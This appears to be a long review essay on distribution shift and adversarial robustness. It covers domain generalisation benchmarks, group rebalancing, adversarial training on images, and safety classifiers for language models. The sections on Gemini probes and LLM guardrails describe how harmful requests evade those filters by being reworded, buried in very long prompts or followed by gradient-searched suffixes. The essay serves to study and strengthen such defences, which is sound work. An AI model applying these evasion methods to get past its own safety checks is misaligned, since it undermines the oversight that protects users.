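Domain generalisation means training a model on several sources of data, such as photographs and sketches, so that it performs well on a source it has never seen. By 2020 researchers had published many algorithms for this, often tested with different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight popular alternatives on seven datasets, under the same conditions and with equal amounts of tuning. Most of the specialised methods' apparent advantage disappeared. Ordinary training matched the state of the art and beat all its own previously published results, so earlier comparisons had evidently used a weak version of it.

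The researchers also found that the way a developer chooses between trained models affects the result. They compared three ways, and ordinary training had these average accuracies on unseen sources:

| Data used to choose the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training sources | 67.0% |
| Each training source in turn, left out of training | 63.8% |
| Examples from the unseen source itself | 68.9% |

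A developer who does not know what the new data will look like cannot use the last option. On one of the seven datasets, accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 58.5% depending on the choice. If a paper compares methods without fixing this choice, its results may reflect the quality of the selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the benchmark's rules did not explicitly address pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the supposedly unseen source.

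Research on groups within a dataset reached a similar result. In Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a model can score well by looking at the background. Its worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group it handles worst, often waterbirds on land. Some specialised methods, such as Group DRO, train the model to minimise the loss on its worst group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared such methods with two ways of balancing the data, either discarding examples from the larger groups or giving more weight to the smaller ones. Simple balancing did as well as the best specialised methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune.

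*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains why discarding data helps by analysing a classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme training examples. A large group contains more extremes than a small one, and if its distribution has heavy tails, these can push the boundary towards the small group. Cutting the large group to the size of the small one removes this imbalance.

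Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models, and less during training. That choice is difficult when a group is tiny. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each minority group had only two samples, so a model could get both right by luck, and validation accuracy was sometimes a misleading guide to the best settings.

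Developers may not know which examples belong to the neglected group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes finding them by applying a fixed disturbance to every training input after training and recording which predictions flip. Predictions flip much more often for examples that don't fit the shortcut, because these predictions depend on details specific to each input rather than on a shared rule. On Waterbirds, balancing with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Rebalancing can therefore improve accuracy on a neglected group without labels for it, provided that the training data contain some of its members.

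### Pretrained models and broken lines

Larger and better-pretrained models have reduced many of these losses, but often by being more accurate in general. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under gradually increasing changes and found that larger models lost less accuracy. For one family of models, it then controlled for accuracy on ordinary images. The remaining correlation between size and accuracy under these changes was negative (−0.36), so better ordinary accuracy, not the number of parameters, explained the larger models' advantage.

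Language models can also lose accuracy when a request changes in ways that should not matter. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), adding typing errors cut accuracy on one task from 96% to 80%, and rewording the prompt template cut accuracy on another from 98% to 71%. Longer inputs on a third task lowered accuracy only from 97% to 96%.

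A more recent paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), also disputes what the earlier comparisons showed. It examines why ordinary training does so well on popular benchmarks. A model that relies on a shortcut should lose accuracy when the shortcut stops working. According to the paper, these benchmarks do not include shifts that cause this loss, so they cannot show whether a method protects against them. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that researchers tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and that some critical situations need more.

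An average can also hide harmful shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found coherent subsets of widely used shifted test sets in which accuracy on the line does not hold. For example, suppose a shifted test set is 90% common cases and 10% cases where a shortcut misleads the model. An older model gets 80% of the common cases and 60% of the misleading ones right, for an average of 78%. A newer one gets 90% and 40% right, for an average of 85%. The newer model looks more robust overall, although it makes many more mistakes on the misleading cases.

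*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels, combined with nuisance features that are irrelevant to the task, can make accuracy on shifted data fall as accuracy on the original data rises. Clean labels therefore also help to make ordinary test results a useful guide to performance on shifted data.

Specialised training data can help models handle shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process text and images on examples of many different shortcuts. The more kinds of shortcut the training data included, the better the models handled kinds they had not seen. But their accuracy on ordinary examples fell, perhaps because shortcuts had been helping them there.

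### From short prompts to long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural shift that matters for a deployed safety filter. The Google DeepMind team wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Running a probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

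The main training set had 3,175 examples, almost all short. In use, Gemini also receives prompts of up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), such as a request with several code repositories attached. The researchers built long test prompts by adding repositories to harmful and harmless requests.

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose that 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5, which clearly indicates a harmful prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

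An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but the ordinary tokens in a very long prompt can still outweigh them. If each harmful token in this example had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens would make up 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 10% in the long one.

The team tried two fixes. The first added long prompts to the attention probe's training data. The second changed the architecture so that the probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which prevents harmless text elsewhere in the prompt from diluting a high score. The table compares these probes with two Gemini models that classified the prompts directly.

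| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Window probe, trained without long prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

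New data alone removed about 98% of the original attention probe's misses on long attacks, and the new architecture alone removed about 97%. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because the activations were too large to fit in the processors' memory. Each change also raised the false positive rate on long prompts from zero to just over 1%. For the window probe, this is probably because a longer prompt contains more windows, and one high score is enough to block it. A related design that took the maximum over single tokens blocked 82% of the long harmless prompts.

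The attention probe and the window probe performed almost equally well on short attacks, but the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks, while the window probe missed 3%. As with the tumour detectors, a test on data similar to the training data could not have revealed this difference. Both repairs count as standard practice, but the researchers had to know to expect long prompts. The new architecture reduced the need to train on long prompts, but the researchers still needed them for testing.

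Careful tuning helped much less than the choice of architecture. The team trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Compared with a typical run, this lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points. A typical run of the best architecture beat a typical run of the averaging probe by 3.9 points.

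The miss rates depend on the team's thresholds. When the thresholds gave less weight to misses, the window probe missed 10% of the long attacks and the original attention probe missed 92%. The repair only partly carried over to other natural changes. The window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 36% for the attention probe. The training set included only 41 such attacks, so more data might help.

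### Is ordinary training enough?

These results support trying better data, balancing and a suitable architecture before adopting a specialised algorithm. They do not show that the resulting classifier will be reliable enough. Ordinary training did very well in the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, yet its average accuracy was 67.0%, so it misclassified about a third of the unseen images.

The line itself implies that very reliable classifiers have the most to lose, relative to where they started. With the slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, the same shift has these effects:

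| Original error rate | Error rate after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| 0.01% | 0.46% | 46 times |

To have an error rate of 0.1% after this shift, a classifier would need an error rate of about 1 in 200,000 before it. This calculation extends the line to error rates much lower than those in the image studies, and a real shift could have a different slope. But the calculation shows how a filter with no unusual weakness could follow the line exactly and still lose most of its reliability.

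The inference fails when an attacker chooses the shift. Miller and colleagues proved that a straight line appears in a simple model where the data move in a random direction, independent of the classifier. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one direction that affects a given classifier's score. With the 100,000 dimensions of their simulation, typically only about 1/316 of the movement is in that direction, so the shift has a similar effect on every classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can put all of the movement in that direction, so two models with the same ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracy under attack.

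The Gemini probes show the same separation in practice. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword harmful requests to disguise their purpose, and counted only rewordings that still led to a harmful answer. They used single rewordings because an attacker that learned from feedback over ten rounds did no better than repeating the first round, though a skilled human attacker might do better. Switching from the attention probe to the window probe had cut misses on long attacks by 85 percentage points, but it cut misses on the disguised requests only from 43.4% to 42.5%.

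## Why does ordinary training fail against an attacker who searches for errors?

Ordinary training rewards accuracy on the inputs a classifier usually receives, but an attacker looks for unusual ones, such as the disguised requests that got past the Gemini probes. Most research on this problem uses image classifiers, where a program can find errors without a person checking them.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

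A loss function *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small over the usual distribution of examples:

average loss = E[*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising a different quantity:

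worst-case loss = E[max(δ ∈ *S*) *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

Here *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each example, the attacker picks the change δ in *S* that raises the loss most, and the formula averages the resulting losses. The attack is the search for that change, and adversarial training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss.

In most image research, *S* contains every change that shifts each pixel value by at most a small amount ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each value can shift by about 3% of the range, which people hardly notice. For a text filter, *S* would contain every rewrite of a dangerous request that keeps it dangerous. Small edits such as misspellings are only part of that set, so a filter that withstands every small edit may still fail on a complete rewrite.

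As with the false negative rate, the average error can be low even when the worst case is very bad. For example, every test image could have a misclassified neighbour that almost never occurs in ordinary use.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can try every change in *S*, so researchers approximate the worst case with a search. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would make the classifier do worse. The search works as follows:

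1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, with step size α and projection Π, each step is

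*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α sgn(∇*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

An older and weaker method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might find errors that this one missed. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. More restarts would therefore probably add little, although a search that doesn't rely on gradients might still find inputs with higher loss.

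### A thousand weak features and one strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem simple enough to work through by hand. In the version here, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong feature, also +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also sees 1,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1*y* and variance 1, so each has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time.

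The sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 99.9% of the time. If the label is +1, the sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √1000, or about 31.6, so it is negative only when it falls more than 3.16 standard deviations below its mean.

Now suppose that an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, which is only a fifth of a weak feature's standard deviation. He moves every weak feature by 0.2 away from the label, which changes its mean from 0.1*y* to −0.1*y*. If the label is +1, the mean of the sum falls from 100 to −100, and the sum's sign is right only 0.1% of the time.

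Random changes of the same size barely affect accuracy, which stays at 99.9%. If a coin flip decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.2, the changes mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 6, compared with 200 for the chosen changes. The strong feature remains reliable in both cases because a change of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1.

| Rule | Unaltered | Random changes of 0.2 | Chosen changes of 0.2 |
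|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best combination of all features | 99.97% | 99.96% | 0.3% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calls the original example somewhat misleading because it suggests that the fragile features alone give the best accuracy. The middle row takes this into account. The best rule there also uses the strong feature, with about 15 times the weight of a single weak one, but is still almost useless under attack.

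A developer who compared these rules by held-out accuracy would choose the middle one and reject the only one that withstands an attack. Unlimited data would not change this choice, because the middle rule is the most accurate on ordinary inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other rule avoids the problem. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, while the strong feature is wrong on 5%. When the strong feature is wrong, the classifier must therefore follow the weak features at least four times out of five. After the attack reverses the weak features, the other 95% of inputs look just like those cases, so the classifier follows the misleading weak features just as often. At most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all inputs, can stay correct. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with an error rate of *e* on ordinary inputs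 has an accuracy under attack of at most *ep*/(1 − *p*). At 99.9% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 1.9%.

They also proved that a standard linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on such data has more than 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs but less than 1% under attack. Training on the worst-case loss gives 95% on both. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) has a similar result for a similar mix of features, with more than 99% accuracy without the attack and less than 0.2% under it.

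A developer who knew which features were fragile could leave them out. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits using only the features best correlated with the label, and ordinary training made it robust. Adding the weaker features back made it more accurate but less robust. Developers can't use this method on a language model because nobody has a list of its fragile features.

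### Random noise does not replace a search

Adding random noise to training data is a common form of augmentation and takes less compute than adversarial training, but it would achieve almost nothing in the worked example. The weak features are still informative after random changes, so ordinary training on the noisy data would learn nearly the same rule.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They attacked each version of the network with the single-step method, changing each pixel by up to 25% of its range. These changes are large, but the digits remain readable because the images are almost entirely black and white.

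| Training | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| With a random 25% change up or down in each pixel | 86.2% |
| With random changes of up to 25% | 90.4% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% |

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this vulnerability with the same arithmetic as in the example. If a linear classifier has *n* inputs and its weights have average size *m*, an attacker who changes every input by ε, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by ε*mn*. The effect of random changes grows only with the square root of *n*. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They also reported that dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), pretraining and averaging several models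 did not significantly reduce the vulnerability.

Testing a classifier on random noise can still reveal that there are errors close to the original images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that even networks trained on noisy images misclassified some randomly altered versions of most test images. A network's average error rate on noisy images may look acceptable even though an attacker can find an error close to almost any image.

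### How far ordinary image classifiers fall

The losses on real images are nearly as large as in the worked example. All three classifiers below had ordinary training.

| Classifier | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 3s against 7s (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 25% of the range | 98.4% | 1% |
| Network, handwritten digits (Mądry and colleagues) | 30% | 99.2% | 6.4% |
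| Network, small photographs (Salvatore and colleagues) | 3% | 94.8% | 0% |

The first two results come from the single-step attack, so a stronger search could only lower them. The third comes from AutoAttack, a standard test that combines several strong attacks. Under attack, the network in the last row did worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten classes.

### Would more ordinary data be enough?

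More data could not help in the worked example, because the most accurate rule was fragile. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a problem where one rule is both accurate and robust, but learning it takes many more examples than learning one that is only accurate.

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" (2018) models two classes as clouds of points in *d* dimensions, scattered by random noise around opposite centres. The learner reverses the sign of every example from one class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With a suitable amount of noise, one training example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, 99% accuracy requires a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√*d*.

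For example, suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, each centre has a value of +1 or −1 in every dimension, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The attacker can change each value by 0.5. A classifier trained on one example is right on about 99.99% of ordinary inputs and almost none of the attacked ones. With ten examples, it is right on about 99.5% of attacked inputs.

With one training example, the learned weights are mostly noise. On an ordinary input, the errors from these noisy weights largely cancel across 10,000 dimensions. The attacker prevents this by shifting each input value in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, so the errors add up instead. Averaging ten examples cuts the noise in the weights by a factor of about three, which leaves the attacker much less to exploit.

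Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to every learning method. With fewer than ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, up to a constant factor, the expected error under attack is almost 50%, about the same as guessing. Adversarial training cannot make up for this shortage of data. But the averaging rule uses no attacked examples, so in this model enough ordinary data makes the classifier robust.

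This supports standard practice more than the worked example does, and real data may behave partly like each model. On small photographs, Schmidt and colleagues found that a network trained on attacked images fitted its training images even when they were attacked. On the test set, it classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, which suggests that a shortage of data was at least part of the problem. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack kept improving with more training data after accuracy on unaltered images had levelled off.

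The structure of the data also matters. When every feature takes one of only two values, a classifier can round each input to the nearer value before classifying it, which removes small changes. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this restores the lower data requirement in a two-valued version of their problem. On handwritten digits, which are nearly two-valued, adding a rounding layer to an ordinary network made it almost as robust as the best methods of the time against changes of up to 10%. Rounding needs no search, but the designer must know exactly what kind of change to expect.

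### Are the fragile features real?

In the worked example, the weak features are related to the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real images contain such features too. They call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[*y* *f*(*x*)] is above zero, and robust if the correlation stays positive after the attacker makes the most damaging change allowed. On this view, ordinary training picks up fragile features because they help predict the label, and nothing in the training favors features that people can see.

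In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers trained a classifier on labels that look wrong to people. They chose a random new label for each training image, then changed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it that way. An image of a dog, for example, might be altered and labelled "cat". A new network trained on the altered images and their new labels was 63.3% accurate on the original, correctly labelled test set of small photographs, far above the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained on the original data reached 95.3%.

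A second, harder version gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. A network that relied on the visible content would have learned to answer wrongly on the real test set, but the network trained on these labels was still 43.7% accurate there. The small changes must have contained information that also holds for ordinary images.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both on unaltered images and under attack. This shows that the data can be a source of the weakness, but the method still requires a search for errors, because the network used to filter the images was trained adversarially.

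If fragile features are real, correcting labels will not remove them, because the examples containing them are already labeled correctly. Fragile features also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features.

Critics have raised several objections. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features, so a new network cannot learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one cause of vulnerability. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the visible information had leaked into the randomly labelled training set. The effect was small, and leakage cannot easily explain the second version of the experiment, where the visible information points to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the broader conclusion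 by comparing features across training methods. A feature that helps one kind of classifier may be a shortcut specific to how that classifier was trained, rather than a general fact about the images.

Other work attributes this weakness more to how networks learn. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that ordinary training of certain two-layer networks favours fragile solutions even when robust ones exist. The proof concerns attacks on the training examples and does not cover deeper networks. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) finds the same tendency when the data form well-separated clusters, where the trained network classifies new examples accurately but is easy to attack. Unlike in the worked example, accuracy does not require a fragile network in these cases.

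*Feature Averaging* (2024) suggests that more detailed labels could sometimes make a network more robust. A network trained with only two broad labels blended the distinct features within each class into an average, but training with ten finer labels kept the features apart. Improving labels is standard practice, so it might add some robustness without any search for errors. But the paper also shows that a network can classify the training classes perfectly and still be fragile, so finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness.

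Two papers identify superposition as a cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. One common image network, for example, has 512 dimensions to distinguish 1,000 classes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that the overlap does little harm on natural inputs, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and an image network, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

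Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a network assigned to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence, and measured how many dimensions these images varied in. For the ordinary network in the earlier table, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural photographs of a class vary in only about 20. The region that the network labels "cat" therefore nearly fills the space of possible images, and almost any other image is close to it. Testing on ordinary images leaves most of this space unexamined. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, though this correlation doesn't show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks had regions far larger than those of natural images.

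### Scaling with and without a defence

Larger models are more accurate, and under some of these explanations they could also resist attacks better. For example, a larger network could have less overlap between features. Mądry and colleagues found that increasing the size of an ordinarily trained network improved its resistance to the single-step attack. Size mattered even more with adversarial training. Their smallest networks learned with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they failed to learn and gave the same answer for every image.

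Very large training sets have not removed the problem. CLIP, a model trained on a massive dataset to match images with text, is also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images it matched strongly with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. They found much the same result when they used a string of random letters instead of a phrase.

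For text classifiers, the most direct evidence comes from the 2025 version of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The researchers fine-tuned two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, on tasks such as detecting spam and judging which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack used gradients to search for a short string of meaningless text that changed the classifier's answer when added to the end of an input. The researchers counted only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack.

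Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to robustness, since even the smallest spam classifier was about 98% accurate and the largest about 99%.

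Dedicated safety filters show a similar inconsistency. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared ten filters. The 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma did better than the 9-billion version, and the 1-billion version of LlamaGuard-3 did better than the 8-billion version. These are only two pairs, and differences in training could explain the results, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger filter is reliably safer.

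Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. On several tasks in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Adversarial training also took far less computing power than increasing model size. For the Pythia spam classifiers, it cut the success rate of one fixed attack from 50% to under 10% while using 0.001% as much computing power as pretraining. Increasing the model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters had multiplied the computing power needed for pretraining by more than fifty, and it made the classifier easier to attack.

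When the researchers compared models given the same amount of computation for adversarial training, the smaller ones were more robust. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more computation. A small model therefore makes better use of the available computation if a program can generate and label the attacks. But a larger model may be worth the extra computation when people have to write or check every example, as they did for Redwood's injury filter, because it learns more from each one.

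Attackers also benefit from more computing power. For every model size tested, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computing power to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. If the attacker's requirement grew as the 0.7th power of the defender's, for instance, each doubling by the defender would raise it by only about 60%. Larger models started from a better position, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually require less computing power than attack if this trend continues. They are extrapolating from models of up to about 12 billion parameters and a narrow family of attacks.

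The gains also depended on where the attacker put the meaningless text. All the adversarial training examples had it at the end. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through the input, the larger spam classifiers kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When it was at the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

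## What does adversarial training add, and how much of its progress is ordinary practice?

Adversarial training protected spam classifiers from attack much more reliably than increasing model size did. The record for image classifiers is longer, with researchers testing them on one small benchmark under nearly the same rules since 2017. Accuracy under attack has since risen by about 25 percentage points, mostly from tuning, extra data and scale, but all of these models were trained on attacked images.

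### One training step

Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

min(θ) E[max(δ ∈ *S*) *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

Mądry and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. One training step worked as follows:

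1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Attack the current network with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), changing each pixel value by 2 per step.
3. Compute the network's loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower that loss.
5. Discard the attacked images and take the next batch, so that the next attack faces the updated network.

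Step 4 might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst change δ can be different once the parameters have moved. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, shows that the step does lower it if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

Step 2 accounts for most of the extra computing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put a training step with the now common ten-step attack at nine times the computing of an ordinary one. A rough count gives the same figure. Suppose that running the network on an image takes one unit of computing, tracing the loss back to the image takes another, and working out how to change the parameters takes a third. An ordinary training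 step then takes three units. Each attack step takes two, because it leaves the parameters alone, so ten take 20. Many recent models train on both the original image and the attacked one, so the final update takes six units and the attack needs one more. The total is 27 units, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

### Progress on CIFAR-10

Scores are comparable only if they were measured under the same attack. The 2017 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD, but later papers mostly report results under AutoAttack, a stronger attack that the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues retrained a similar network with the 2017 method, and it scored 48.7% under AutoAttack. The original network would probably score lower, because they kept the best version saved during training rather than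 the last.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compares its models with earlier ones under AutoAttack, including models from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), and work by Gowal and colleagues.

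| Year | Model | Main change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry's method, as retrained in 2020 | Starting point | 86.1% | 48.7% |
| 2020 | Rice and colleagues | Early stopping, more weight decay | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Larger network, among other changes | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | Generated images and augmentation | 88.5% | 64.2% |
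| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Better and more generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Better balance of size and data, more computing | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 score was a record when Bartoldson and colleagues published it. The attack used in training had changed little since 2017.

### Early stopping against newer algorithms

By 2020 researchers had proposed many improvements to the training algorithm. One of the best known, TRADES, balances accuracy on original images against resistance to attack. Rice and colleagues found that the 2017 method with early stopping matched TRADES's reported accuracy of 56.6% under PGD, which had seemed a large advance.

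"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" repeated the 2017 adversarial training method and tested the network throughout. Accuracy under attack reached 56.8% shortly after the schedule first reduced the size of the training updates. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the network was still improving on attacked training images. TRADES also depended on early stopping. In the paper's reproduction, its accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% with further training. When stopped early, the 2017 method scored 57.7%, slightly above the published TRADES result for the same network and attack.

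Using test results to choose when to stop training leaks information from the test set. Rice and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on a smaller network, using 1,000 held-out training images to choose when to stop. Accuracy under attack was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test set, so the leak had little effect.

Early stopping is a standard technique, but it matters far more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where test results usually keep improving. When Rice and colleagues continued training a public ImageNet model, its accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They also tried other standard remedies for overfitting, but only adding 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled clearly improved on early stopping. Combining the two raised the smaller network's accuracy under attack to 59.8%.

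### Weight decay and other settings

Weight decay pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, which limits how closely it can fit the training data. Pang and colleagues reviewed the settings in tens of papers on adversarial training and found three common values. They then trained the same network with different values:

| Weight decay | 2017 method, unaltered | 2017 method, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
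|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 46.4% | not reported |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 52.2% | 53.8% |

At equal weight decay, the newer TRADES algorithm scores about two points higher than the 2017 method. But raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds about three points to either method, so the 2017 method with the higher value beats TRADES with the lower value, which its developers used. Comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one can therefore easily make a gain from the settings look like a gain from the algorithm.

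Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changes in the table, so a developer who tuned the network on those images would have had no reason to choose the setting that best resists attack. Adjusting weight decay is standard practice, but finding the right value here requires testing the network against an attack.

The strength of the attack used for testing also matters. Pang and colleagues tried a method that makes training attacks milder by stopping them early. On a smaller network, one version raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.5% to 86.6%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only from 53.6% to 53.2%. But accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, fell from 48.5% to 46.0%. Tested only with PGD, the method would have seemed to cause almost no loss of robustness.

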